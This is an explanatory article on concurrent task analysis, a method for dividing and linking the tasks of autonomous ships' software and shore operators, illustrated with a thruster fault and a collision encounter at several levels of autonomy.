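# Concurrent task analysis for autonomous ships: how it divides work between humans and automation, and how it is used to assess risk

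## Autonomous ships, shore operators and task analysis

Concurrent task analysis (CoTA) is a method for studying the safety of ships whose work is split between software on board and people on land. An analyst breaks down, side by side, the tasks of the ship's control system and of each person who supervises it, and marks every point where one party depends on another. Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh introduced the method in 2020 for ships at risk of collision, in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety*. CoTA is one half of a larger method, Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA).

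### What counts as an autonomous ship

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. This definition closely follows the wording of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for cargo ships, a MASS must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that supports or replaces work the crew on board would otherwise do, so more automation does not by itself make a ship a MASS.

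IMO earlier sorted these ships into four degrees of autonomy so that it could check its existing treaties against each. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists them as follows.

| Degree | Who or what controls the ship | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers, with automated processes and decision support | Yes |
| Two | People at another location | Yes, and able to take control |
| Three | People at another location | No |
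| Four | The ship's own operating system | Not stated |

The scale combines where control lies with whether anyone is aboard, although the two can vary separately. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018) treats them separately. A fully crewed ship can be highly autonomous, and an uncrewed ship can have almost no autonomy if someone on land is steering it. A single number for the whole ship also hides differences between its functions. Navigation may be autonomous while the engine room is under remote control and mooring still needs crew on deck. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) notes that IMO for this reason built its new code around functions and operations instead of the four degrees. The degrees are still used as shorthand, but engineers more often speak of a level of autonomy, meaning how much of the work the ship does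 by itself.

### Why there are still operators

A shore control centre is a room on land from which people supervise or steer ships. The IMO calls it a remote operations centre. Rødseth and colleagues describe two ways of running one. In supervisory control, an operator monitors several ships and occasionally changes a speed or a track, without steering any of them. In remote control, the operator sends commands directly to one ship, either because its automation cannot cope with the situation or because it never had much autonomy.

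Removing the shore control room altogether would be difficult because the ship's software would have to handle every situation at sea. Such software is very hard to build, and Rødseth and colleagues think it may be impossible. Software that handles most situations and calls for help in the rest is much simpler. In this design, which they call constrained autonomy, the ship has programmed limits, such as a maximum deviation from its planned track, and must alert a person before it goes beyond them. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned merchant ships, concluded that the concept would normally need a continuously staffed shore control centre to be cost-effective.

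In its rules, IMO assumes that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people in charge should always be able to take over. Every ship should have a human master, who may be ashore. Operators should also be able to verify decisions the system initiates. Their job can therefore include monitoring, approving and taking over, sometimes within the same hour.

An officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll and look out of the window. Operators ashore lose this direct perception and depend on data from the vessel, as Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*. A fault in a camera or radio link can therefore leave them with wrong or incomplete information about the sea around the ship.

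### Ships in service in 2026

The container ship *Yara Birkeland* is the best-known case. It holds 120 standard twenty-foot containers and carries fertiliser from a plant in southern Norway to the ports of Brevik and Larvik, about 7 and 30 nautical miles away according to gCaptain. Kongsberg, the Norwegian group whose maritime arm supplies the technology, reported in 2024 that the crew had gone from five to three and would soon be two, with people on the bridge at all times because the law requires it. The ship's owner, Yara, says it sails and docks autonomously, but people still moored it by hand, and a trial period due to end in 2024 had overrun.

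One control centre supervises *Yara Birkeland* together with *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric cargo vessels of the Norwegian grocery company ASKO. The centre was approved to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that it began a trial with three in February 2026. On the first shift, one operator ashore worked with bridge teams on all three ships. *Therese* had two people on the bridge after a colleague moved ashore. Jobs are moving ashore one at a time. Kongsberg Maritime had already obtained approval in principle for a chief engineer to monitor and control the power, ballast and deck machinery of the same three vessels from a desk.

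The survey company Ocean Infinity runs several uncrewed vessels at once for coastal surveillance in the Middle East, with operators at an onshore centre who watch and intervene, according to *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026). Haagensen is an executive at the company and has a commercial interest in its services, but the description fits the wider market. *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) reports that small uncrewed craft already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines commercially, while a large cargo ship crossing an ocean with no crew remains a longer-term prospect. Larger projects are still at the trial stage, including Japan's, which has four vessels and two control centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

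### One voyage, several divisions of work

A ship's level of autonomy is dynamic if it can change during a voyage.

On a passage of the kind Rødseth and colleagues describe, an unmanned cargo ship is close to fully autonomous in open water. The software keeps the ship on its track and keeps a lookout, and an operator checks on it occasionally while monitoring several others. If traffic becomes so heavy that avoiding other vessels would take the ship off its track by more than its programmed limit, the software alerts the operator, who has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. Later, as the ship nears port, the operator takes remote control, aided by automatic track-keeping and berthing control.

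*Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels* (Porathe, 2014) describes the MUNIN concept, in which a crew on board handles the ship near harbour. The ship sails unmanned only between dropping off one harbour pilot and picking up the next. Operators ashore steer it only in exceptional cases.

In both designs, tasks move between software and people during the voyage. For example, the software might keep the lookout alone at noon and share it with a person at two o'clock, and during the handover each may be relying on the other to do it. A task list that is correct for the open sea will therefore be wrong for the port approach. Ramos and colleagues listed the failure to account for a dynamic level of autonomy as one of the shortcomings of existing methods.

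### Hierarchical task analysis

CoTA grew out of hierarchical task analysis. In the 1950s, automation was reducing the physical effort of industrial and military jobs and increasing the mental effort of monitoring and controlling machinery. Time-and-motion study, which recorded a worker's movements, was of little use for jobs that consisted mostly of watching dials and making decisions. British psychologists therefore developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, at first for training process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003), written by one of those psychologists, describes the technique's history and principles.

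The analysis begins with goals rather than actions because people doing a complex job reach the same goal in different ways. A goal is a state of affairs, such as "the ship is secure at the berth". The analyst splits it into sub-goals: the ship is off the berth, the ship is alongside, and the mooring lines are secured. The analyst can then split each sub-goal again. This process, called re-description, produces a tree of goals. The sub-goals under each goal should not overlap and should together cover everything that goal requires.

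At every level, the analyst describes an operation by its goal, the input that triggers it, the action, and the feedback that indicates success. Annett borrows the example of hammering a nail. The input is a nail that sticks out of the wood, the action is a blow, and the feedback is a second look at the nail. Missing input or feedback can cause failure even when the person performs the action perfectly.

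A tree does not show the order of events, so each set of sub-goals also needs a plan. The simplest plan is a fixed sequence, such as approaching, coming alongside and making fast. A plan can also be a choice, such as waiting outside the harbour if the wind is above a limit, or it can require two things at once, such as watching the traffic throughout the approach. Annett calls this last kind time-sharing, and it requires one person to divide their attention or team members to pass information to each other.

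Re-description could continue down to the movement of a finger on a key, so the analyst needs a stop rule. The classic rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the loss it would cause is acceptably low. This saves effort and keeps attention on the dangerous parts of a job, but analysts often have to estimate both numbers, and two analysts may well stop at different depths. CoTA instead uses fixed stop rules to make results comparable and reproducible (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023, *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*). Task analysis traditionally concerns systems that include at least one person and focuses on that person's work. CoTA also includes a task tree for the ship's software.

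Designers can use a finished task analysis for function allocation, which means deciding which agent, human or software, performs each function. Safety analysts can use it for human reliability analysis, which identifies the ways people can fail at a task and estimates how likely each failure is. As a step toward this, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019), in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, produced a hierarchical task analysis of the shore operators' part in avoiding a collision. They observed that research had made great progress on sensors and avoidance algorithms but had rarely examined the operators' tasks and failures. A task analysis is also relevant to mental workload, the demand that tasks place on an operator relative to the operator's capacity, although it lists only the demands. Workload can be too low as well as too high, which matters for shore operators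 because they spend most of their time watching.

### Failures between the parts

Hierarchical task analysis took one of its ideas from systems engineering, and the idea carries a condition that autonomous ships tend to break. If a system has several independent sources of error, the variance of the total error (the square of its typical size) is the sum of the separate variances:

σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + …

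If one source of error puts a ship 3 metres off position and another puts it 4 metres off, the typical total error is √(9 + 16) = 5 metres. Halving the larger error reduces the total to about 3.6 metres, while halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 4.3 metres. It therefore helps to examine a system's components separately, find the one with the largest error and fix that one.

The sum is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. If they always rise and fall together, the total in this example is 7 metres, and inspecting either component alone would not reveal this. A ship and its operator can fail together in many ways. For example, when both rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can mislead both the detection software and the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

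A system can fail without anyone making a faulty judgement. Porathe retells a case from the psychologist Donald Norman, in which an aircraft flies on autopilot while one engine slowly loses power. Without alerting the crew, the autopilot compensates for the uneven thrust until it can correct no further, and the aircraft rolls into a dive. The autopilot worked as its designers intended, but a human co-pilot would have mentioned much earlier that they were having to correct more and more. An analyst who studied the engine, the autopilot and the captain separately could easily overlook this missing message between agents.

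Safe operation of a MASS relies heavily on collaboration between people and the autonomous system, but the methods available did not deal with it adequately. Analysts who studied equipment, software and operator separately had no natural place to record that one agent's task has to wait for another's output. Ramos and colleagues set out to solve this problem. IMO's code now uses the term "systemic failure" for a failure that can come from unforeseen interactions or dependencies among the elements of a system, as well as from a malfunctioning component.

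H-SIA combines CoTA with existing risk analysis tools. An event sequence diagram lays out what can happen after an initiating event, such as another vessel appearing on a collision course, and branches on the success or failure of each step. It covers the scenario at a high level, with events for all the agents, and the CoTA breaks down the tasks that each agent has to perform. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of basic failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network is a graph of causes and effects with conditional probabilities attached, so that evidence about one factor changes the estimates for others. The 2020 version of H-SIA had only the event sequence diagram and the CoTA, and a later extension added fault trees.

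## How tasks are broken down and linked

A CoTA starts from a finished event sequence diagram and specifies what each agent has to do for the events in it to go well. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, described how to build one in seven steps. Thieme and colleagues later gave a shorter list of steps in the same order.

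### From events to tasks

The analyst first chooses the agents, because each agent gets its own task tree. A ship with one operator needs two trees, and a safety supervisor would add a third.

The next step is to define Task 0, the top-level goal that the agents must achieve together. This goal is usually to recover from the initiating event, for example by avoiding a collision, but it can also be normal operation.

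The analyst then turns each event in the diagram into a high-level task in the tree of the agent that mainly acts in that event. For example, the event "detection of the collision candidate by the autonomous ship" becomes the ship's task "detect the collision candidate". Ramos and colleagues recommend keeping a table that pairs every event with the number of its task. An analyst can later use the table to pick out the tasks on a single path through the diagram. These tasks form a scenario-specific CoTA, which an analyst can also build directly from the path without doing the full analysis first.

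CoTA includes parallel tasks, which an agent performs continuously to support all other tasks. They usually involve gathering data, monitoring or communicating with another agent. The diagram does not show them because continuous work, such as reading a ship's sensors, is not a distinct event. The analyst therefore has to add them from knowledge of how the system works.

Re-description begins only then, and it continues until the stop rules are met. In the 2019 version, the analyst finishes by going back over the trees and highlighting the interface tasks, where one agent depends on another. Thieme and colleagues moved this work into the stop rules, so the analyst must look for such dependencies before finishing a branch.

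### Information, decision, action

The stop rules depend on the Information, Decision, Action (IDA) model. Smidts, Shen and Mosleh published it in 1997 to describe how the operators of a nuclear power plant respond to an accident, and Mosleh went on to become one of the four inventors of CoTA. The model divides an operator's response into three phases:

- Information (I): collecting information and doing the first processing of it.
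- Decision (D): assessing the situation and deciding what to do.
- Action (A): doing it.

Suppose a pipe in the plant begins to leak. The operator sees the pressure falling (I), concludes that there is a leak and decides to isolate the pipe (D), and closes a valve (A).

People fail in different ways in each phase. The operator might never look at the gauge, might look but blame a faulty sensor, or might understand the reading but close the wrong valve. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes how analysts of human error assign each lowest-level task in a hierarchical task analysis to a phase to find the points where a person could fail. The phases also help with design. In *Safety hazard identification of inspection and maintenance operations for Automated Driving Systems*, Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues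 (2023) use them to work out how the information for each task reaches the agent, what the agent must already know in order to decide, and what equipment the action requires.

CoTA applies the same three phases to the ship. This extension is fairly natural because the ship's software also collects data, assesses a situation and sends commands to machinery. *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, a project page from the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, a research centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, treats a software task as a function in a program. On this view, task analysis closely resembles the functional breakdown that programmers often make anyway.

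When every branch ends in a single phase, both trees are broken down into units of the same size. Without a common unit, an analyst might leave the ship's part at "handle machinery faults" but follow the operator's part down to "click the acknowledge button", and nobody could tell which piece of the ship's work the click belongs to. Ending in single phases also makes the links much easier to draw, because a link usually runs from an action of one agent (sending something) to the information phase of another (receiving it).

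People and software work differently, even though they share these labels. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) apply IDAC, a later version of the model that covers a whole crew, to remote operators and driverless vehicles. They compare an operator's attention with how a vehicle's computer allocates its resources, and an operator's fatigue with the wear on its sensors. But they note that machines make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. An operator may misjudge a fault after a night of false alarms, while software may misjudge it because its programmers set a threshold too high. Both are failures in the D phase, but they need very different remedies. CoTA shows where a decision takes place, but other methods are needed to analyze how it could go wrong.

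### When to stop

Thieme and colleagues tell the analyst to keep re-describing tasks until the following rules are satisfied:

1. **One phase.** Each sub-task belongs to only one of the I, D and A phases.
2. **Explicit interface tasks.** If a task depends on another agent, or if its output is information or a command for another agent, the analyst continues until the interaction is clear.
3. **Explicit trigger tasks.** If an agent should perform a task only because an earlier task had a certain outcome, the analyst continues until that dependence is clear.

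An interface task can be at either end of a link. According to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, the link carries a command, a request or data. A trigger task concerns the order in which tasks happen, and both linked tasks may belong to the same agent. For example, a ship's software sounds an alarm only because it has first determined that something is wrong.

A task can be of more than one type. Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues (2024), in *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications*, label one of a truck safety driver's tasks as both parallel and trigger. The driver checks throughout the trip whether the automation can still handle the driving, and the result determines whether the driver has to carry out a fallback plan.

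Unlike the classic stop rule of hierarchical task analysis, none of these rules requires an estimate of probability or loss. This gives analysts less to disagree about, but it also gives them no reason to spend more effort on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones. An analyst who applied the rules strictly would split the software's routine log-keeping as finely as its collision avoidance. Thieme and colleagues avoided this in their study of a passenger ferry by re-describing only the tasks they considered most important for risk. They acknowledge that a full analysis might reveal more information that the agents need.

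### Plans

CoTA takes over the plans of hierarchical task analysis and adds to them. Cosmin-Spanoche and colleagues write them with four signs.

| Plan | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 -> 2 | Sequence | The agent performs 1 and then 2 |
| 1 // 2 | Parallel | The agent performs 1 and 2 at the same time |
| 1 — 2 | Triggered | The outcome of 1 determines whether the agent performs 2 |
| 1 or 2 | Exclusive | The agent performs either 1 or 2, but not both |

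An arrow means that the second task always follows the first, whereas after a long dash the second task may never happen. Most of the emergency tasks in a tree, for example, never happen on a good voyage. Ramos and colleagues also describe a plan for decisions, in which the agent performs task 1, then task 2 if some condition holds or task 3 if it does not. In the four-sign notation, this is a trigger followed by an exclusive choice.

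The signs show the order of tasks but not how long they take. A plan can show that the ship waits for an operator's answer, but not how long it can safely wait.

### An overheating thruster

In an invented example, one of an uncrewed ship's two thrusters begins to overheat. The ship detects the fault, raises an alarm and waits for an operator ashore to tell it whether to run the thruster at half power or shut it down. The emergency procedure that Thieme and colleagues wrote for their ferry has the same outline. The ferry detects a problem, sends an alarm and eventually follows a person's commands.

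The agents are the ship (S) and the operator (O), and Task 0 is to bring the ship into a safe state. There are five high-level tasks and eleven sub-tasks.

| High-level task | Sub-task | Phase | Type and link |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Monitor the thruster (parallel) | S1.1 Measure the temperature | I | |
| | S1.2 Send the readings ashore | A | Interface: output to O1.2 |
| S2 Raise the alarm | S2.1 Judge whether the temperature is too high | D | Trigger for S2.2 |
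| | S2.2 Send the alarm | A | Interface: output to O1.1 |
| S3 Carry out the instruction | S3.1 Receive the instruction | I | Interface: input from O2.2. Trigger for S3.2 or S3.3 |
| | S3.2 Run the thruster at half power | A | |
| | S3.3 Shut the thruster down | A | |
| O1 Find out what is wrong | O1.1 Notice the alarm | I | Interface: input from S2.2. Trigger for O1.2 |
| | O1.2 Read the temperatures | I | Interface: input from S1.2 |
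| O2 Instruct the ship | O2.1 Choose half power or shutdown | D | |
| | O2.2 Send the instruction | A | Interface: output to S3.1 |

The ship's overall plan is S1 // (S2 -> S3), so it monitors the thruster throughout while it raises the alarm and then carries out the instruction. The plan for S2 is S2.1 — S2.2, since the ship sends an alarm only if it judges the temperature too high. The plan for S3 is S3.1 — (S3.2 or S3.3). The operator's overall plan is O1 -> O2, with O1.1 — O1.2 within O1 and O2.1 -> O2.2 within O2.

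S2 has two parts because of the first rule. "Raise the alarm" combines a judgement that something is wrong (D) with a transmission (A), and these can fail separately. The software may misjudge the temperature, or it may judge correctly but lose the radio link.

The operator's task O1, finding out what is wrong, has to be split, although the first rule doesn't require it because the whole task is information gathering. The second rule requires the split because the task takes two inputs from the ship that arrive in different ways. The alarm comes automatically, while the operator has to look up the temperature readings. The third rule also requires it, because an operator who never notices the alarm has no reason to look at the readings.

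The analyst can stop at "Send the alarm" (S2.2) because it is a single action with one recipient, and nothing inside it depends on a condition. An engineer could divide it into composing a message, choosing a channel and transmitting, but no rule requires this. If the ship had a satellite link that it used only when the ordinary radio failed, one transmission would depend on the outcome of another, and the third rule would require the analyst to divide the task further.

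The analyst can also stop at "send the instruction" (O2.2), although the operator might have to open a menu, select a thruster and confirm the choice. These steps are all action, and none of them involves the ship until the instruction leaves the control centre. A designer of the operator's screen would want every step, but CoTA stops earlier because its main purpose is to find dependencies between agents.

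Three links connect the two trees, each running from an A to an I. One carries data (the temperatures), one a request (the alarm) and one a command (the instruction). Tracing them backwards reveals a weakness in the design, because the ship's judgement in S2.1 and the operator's reading in O1.2 both depend on the measurement in S1.1. If the sensor reads too low, the ship raises no alarm, and an operator who checked anyway would see a normal temperature. A separate task analysis of the operator would include the step "read the temperatures" but would probably not show that the same sensor feeds the alarm.

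The table also has a gap, because the ship's only task between sending the alarm and receiving an instruction is to monitor a thruster that is getting hotter. The ferry in Thieme and colleagues' study puts itself into a fallback state, such as holding its position, once it has sent the alarm. An analyst could add a task like this to S2, but the stop rules would not prompt it, since they only cover how finely to divide the tasks already on the list.

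### What must go right

Every entry in the table describes something done correctly, such as the operator noticing the alarm or the ship receiving the instruction. This is what Ramos and colleagues mean by calling CoTA success-oriented. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020), which applies the method to underwater vehicles, repeats the description. The trees contain the tasks that the agents must accomplish for each event in the diagram to succeed.

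They can still cover situations in which something has already gone wrong, because an event sequence diagram has branches for failure, and events on those branches can succeed. For instance, if the operator does not answer the alarm, the next event might be that the ship stops on its own. An analyst who includes that event lists what the ship must do to stop.

A list of things that must go right is convenient for design work because it is already close to a procedure, and each interface task implies a requirement. For example, if the operator has to read the temperatures, the ship has to send them and a screen has to display them. The list is also shorter than a list of things that could go wrong, because an operator can miss an alarm in many ways but can usually notice it in only one.

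For risk analysis, an analyst can restate each task in the tree as a failure, so that "notice the alarm" becomes "fails to notice the alarm", but the tree does not give the causes or likelihood of that failure. CoTA's inventors added fault trees for this reason in their second paper, *A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (2020).

Turning tasks around also identifies only failures to do a listed task or to do it properly. An operator who takes manual control of the ship without any alarm, perhaps after mistaking it for another vessel on the screen, has not failed at any of the eleven sub-tasks, so an analyst would have to think of that error separately.

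### Would two analysts draw the same tree?

Ramos and colleagues say that both the stop rules and the flowchart of questions that guides the analyst in building the event sequence diagram help make results reproducible. In the same paper, however, they admit that different analysts may produce different CoTAs, because the choice of parallel tasks and the re-description depend partly on the analyst. They see this as a limitation, but also as an advantage because it lets an analyst fit the level of detail to the purpose of the study.

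The differences can begin with the choice of agents. In their 2023 study, Correa-Jullian and colleagues define an agent as "a sub-system with agency within the system operation", which leaves analysts room to decide what counts as one. They divided a maintenance centre for driverless cars into three sub-agents: coordinators, inspectors and a repair crew. Had they treated the centre as one agent, a message from an inspector to the repair crew would have been internal to it rather than an interface task. Similarly, if an analyst treats a ship's navigation software and engine control as one agent, the second rule does not require the analyst to mark what passes between them.

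The tasks depend on the scenario because high-level tasks come from events. If the analyst leaves an event out of the diagram, it produces no task. Accounts of the method differ on how to assign events. Ramos and colleagues allow some events to relate to both the ship and the operator, but in the 2023 study each pivotal event should belong to only one agent.

Then there is depth, where the rules themselves vary from one publication to the next:

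- The 2019 version has two rules. A task must always belong to a single phase. It must also represent an interaction with another agent, but this second rule applies only to dependent tasks. Trigger tasks do not appear.
- Thieme and colleagues have the three rules above.
- The Garrick Institute lists four, with the identification of parallel tasks as the addition.
- The 2023 study by Correa-Jullian and colleagues cites the same three rules as Thieme and colleagues but tells the analyst to continue until "one of the following conditions" holds.

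The last difference may only be loose wording, but it would change the result. If one condition is enough, the analyst stops breaking down the operator's task "find out what is wrong" once it is labelled I, and the tree doesn't show the separate inputs from the ship. If all three must hold, the analyst has to split the task. The two groups also count interface tasks differently. Thieme and colleagues count one for the sender and one for the receiver, which makes six in the thruster example. Correa-Jullian and colleagues define them as tasks that provide input for other agents, which makes three.

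Analysts following the same rules still have to judge which phase a task belongs to, because there is no sharp line between the first processing of information, which is part of the I phase, and assessing the situation, which is part of the D phase. In the example, software comparing a temperature with a fixed limit is classed as making a decision because an alarm depends on the result, but another analyst could reasonably call it processing. Recognising a ship in a camera image is even harder to classify.

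No published test appears to have had two analysts independently make a CoTA of the same system and compared the results. Experience with hierarchical task analysis, the parent technique, gives some reason for caution. Learners make many kinds of mistakes, such as drawing task boundaries in the wrong place or leaving out mental goals, and experienced analysts can produce different but equally valid analyses of the same job. CoTA's fixed rules probably reduce the variation in depth, but they constrain the choices made before re-description much less.

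Some differences between analysts would matter more than others. Two analysts who disagree about whether "measure the temperature" needs three further steps will still find the same dependencies between ship and operator. If one of them overlooks the link from the temperature sensor to the operator's screen, they will reach different conclusions about whether the operator can catch the ship's mistake. A useful test would therefore compare the analysts' lists of interface tasks first, then the shapes of their trees. Ramos and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the method could benefit from validation on existing autonomous systems and from expert users' feedback.

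## A collision encounter analysed step by step

Ramos and colleagues developed H-SIA from their earlier studies of the operator. In 2018 they examined the operation of an unmanned ship in general terms and identified ways people in the shore control centre could fail. In *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) also reviewed conditions that could affect operators' performance, including boredom and too much information. In 2019 they published *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, a task analysis that used a cognitive model to sort the operator's tasks and identified how an operator could fail at them. They concluded that people can be the ultimate safety barrier against a collision, and that risk assessments need to consider how operator and ship interact.

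A list of the operator's tasks covers only one side of that interaction. Suppose the ship's software overlooks a fishing boat, so the ship's status looks normal and no alarm sounds. The ship may hit the boat even though the operator has arguably not failed at any task on the list.

The 2020 paper added a task tree for the ship, the links between the two trees, and an event sequence diagram showing when each task matters. It also accounted for the level of autonomy. Ramos and colleagues cite a review of ship risk models, which found that the models did not represent software functions well enough, treated operators superficially and gave limited coverage to different modes of operation.

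*Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* illustrates the method with a collision case study. The agents in H-SIA's collision analysis are the autonomous ship and the human operator. To detect a collision candidate (a vessel or object it might hit), the ship has to gather and process data and apply the relevant norms, among other sub-tasks. The main result is a map of where one agent's tasks depend on the other's and where a failure could pass between them. *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–System interaction in autonomy* uses a second collision case study to illustrate the method's use for different ship designs and levels of autonomy.

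### Pairing events with tasks

Event sequence diagrams are a more general form of event trees, which are simpler branching diagrams. They can also show equipment or operators changing state. They represent time only through the order of events.

To draw the diagram, the analyst works through a flowchart of questions about the ship's design and level of autonomy. The answers determine which events the diagram contains. If the ship can turn without waiting for approval, for example, the diagram needs no event in which the operator approves the turn. The analyst therefore has to know the system well before starting. Ramos and colleagues cite Phoenix as a precedent, a human reliability method in which analysts use a flowchart to build a tree of a crew's possible responses.

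The CoTA breaks "the operator accepts the manoeuvre", which may be a single box in the diagram, into a set of tasks for the operator, some of which need data that the ship must already have sent.

In *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload*, Liu and Che (2026) describe an encounter in which an uncrewed autonomous ship is on a collision course with a crewed vessel crossing from its starboard (right) side. They chose a crossing because it is the most common situation leading to collisions. Rule 15 of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) requires a ship with a crossing vessel on its starboard side to keep out of the way, so the autonomous ship has the main responsibility for avoiding the collision. Liu and Che base the operator's tasks on the analyses by Ramos and colleagues.

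Arranged as a sequence of events, the encounter looks like this. The exact division into events, like the ship's sub-tasks further down, is illustrative.

| Event | Agent | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ship detects the other vessel | Ship | Go to 2 | No alert, so the operator has to spot the danger unaided |
| 2. The operator notices the alert | Operator | Go to 3 | The ship waits for an answer |
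| 3. The ship proposes a manoeuvre | Ship | Go to 4 | Go to 6 |
| 4. The operator accepts it | Operator | Go to 5 | Go to 6 |
| 5. The ship carries out the manoeuvre | Ship | Collision avoided, if the manoeuvre was sound | Go to 6, if there is time |
| 6. The operator takes manual control and plans a path | Operator | Go to 7 | Collision, unless the other vessel gets clear |
| 7. The ship follows the operator's commands | Ship | Collision avoided, if the path was sound | Collision, unless the other vessel gets clear |

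The operator may have good reason to answer "no" at event 4 and reject the proposal, and a "yes" may be a mistake.

The same diagram can be used for other encounters. *Risk assessment using Hybrid Causal Logic (HCL) modelling* (2021), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, starts from a vessel on a collision course and covers head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters together. The rules differ by encounter; for example, two ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard, while an overtaking ship must keep clear of the one it is passing. These differences fit most naturally into the ship's task of choosing a manoeuvre.

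### From detection to manoeuvre

The ship and its operator are already performing tasks in parallel before the encounter begins. The ship collects sensor data (I) and sends them ashore (A). The operator monitors the ship's status (I), normally along with that of five other ships. Sending the data and reading them are linked interface tasks.

**Detection.** The ship processes the data on the approaching vessel (I) and judges whether the two are on a collision course (D). This judgement is a trigger task. If they are, the ship sounds an alarm and shows a visual alert in the shore control centre (A), which is an interface task. If the ship wrongly judges that there is no danger, none of the later tasks starts. The parallel tasks continue, so the operator might still notice the other vessel on the screen, but without an alarm or alert to draw their attention to it.

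**Alert.** The operator notices the alert (I) and works out which of the six ships it came from (I). Noticing the alert is both an interface task and a trigger task, as with the thruster alarm.

**Proposal.** The ship chooses a manoeuvre that complies with Rule 15 (D), such as slowing down or turning to starboard to pass behind the other vessel. It then displays the proposal on the operator's screen (A), which is another interface task. If the software finds no solution, because the situation is too complex or a machine has failed, the ship sends a warning instead (A). The search for a manoeuvre is therefore a trigger task that affects the other agent, since its outcome determines whether the operator next assesses a proposal or plans a path.

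**Assessment.** The operator collects information about the ship's equipment, speed, fuel and heading; the waves, weather and surroundings; and the other vessel's speed and direction (I). The operator then reads the proposal (I). Both are interface tasks with input from the ship. Finally, the operator decides whether to accept the manoeuvre (D). This decision triggers either an acceptance or a takeover.

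Liu and Che also allow the operator to contact the other vessel or the vessel traffic service, which monitors shipping from land. The first stop rule splits "consult the other vessel" into asking a question (A) and receiving the answer (I). If the analyst has not made the other vessel an agent, its crew has no task tree, and the analysis will not show what they need to know or do to answer.

This call can be very important because every other input to the assessment comes from the ship. If the ship's radar puts the other vessel in the wrong place, the proposal and the operator's screen will both contain the error, as with the faulty thruster sensor. A radio call gives the operator an independent check, so an analyst may decide to make it a required step.

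**Acceptance.** The operator sends the acceptance (A). The ship receives it (I), which triggers the change of course or speed (A). Sending and receiving are interface tasks. The operator keeps monitoring in parallel, because the other vessel might turn unexpectedly and make an acceptable manoeuvre dangerous.

**Manual control.** If the operator rejects the ship's proposal, or the ship has none, the operator switches the ship to manual control (A). The ship receives the command (I) and stops following its own plan (A). The operator then plans a safe path (D), collecting more information if needed (I), and enters commands or waypoints, which are positions for the ship to pass through (A). The ship receives these (I) and follows them (A). The switch and the commands each create a pair of interface tasks, and each triggers the ship's next action when it arrives.

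Liu and Che list the switch to manual control before the planning of the new path. Unless the designers have arranged otherwise, the ship will probably stay on its collision course while the operator plans. The designers could have the operator plan the path before taking control, or have the ship slow down as soon as it switches to manual.

The choice between commands and waypoints also affects the ship's tree. A ship given a rudder command only has to carry it out (A), but a ship given waypoints still has to decide how to steer between them (D). "Manual" control by waypoints therefore leaves some decisions with the software.

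### The same encounter at other levels of autonomy

In the encounter above, the software proposes an action and a person has to approve it. This is level 2, "human delegated", on a scale from Bureau Veritas, a company that classifies and certifies ships. *Safety Analysis of the Navigation System of Autonomous Ships* (Pikouni, 2020) reproduces the scale. At level 1, the software supports decisions, but a person makes them and carries them out. At level 3, the software decides and acts without waiting for confirmation, and only informs the person. The decisive steps of the crossing at each level are shown below, assuming that the person is ashore.

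| | Level 1, human directed | Level 2, human delegated | Level 3, human supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the manoeuvre | The operator, with advice from the software | The software proposes, the operator confirms | The software |
| What the operator decides | Which path to take | Whether to accept the proposal | Whether to intervene |
| What triggers the turn | The operator's command | The operator's acceptance | The software's own decision |
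| What happens if the operator does nothing | The ship stays on the collision course | The ship stays on the collision course, unless it has a fallback | The ship makes the turn it has chosen |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 removes two interface tasks, the operator sending an acceptance and the ship receiving it. The ship still sends its manoeuvre ashore, but now to notify the operator of what it is doing. The operator's assessment may look almost the same in the task tree, since it involves reading the same data and judging the same manoeuvre, but the ship's next action no longer depends on that assessment unless the operator intervenes.

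At level 2, an operator who misses the alert can cause a collision even when the software has found a good manoeuvre, because the ship waits for permission. At level 3, missing the alert does harm only if the manoeuvre is bad. Level 3 therefore protects better against an inattentive operator, while level 2 protects better against faulty software, provided that the operator can recognise the fault. The task trees show this trade-off, but to choose between the levels, a designer also needs to know how often each kind of failure happens.

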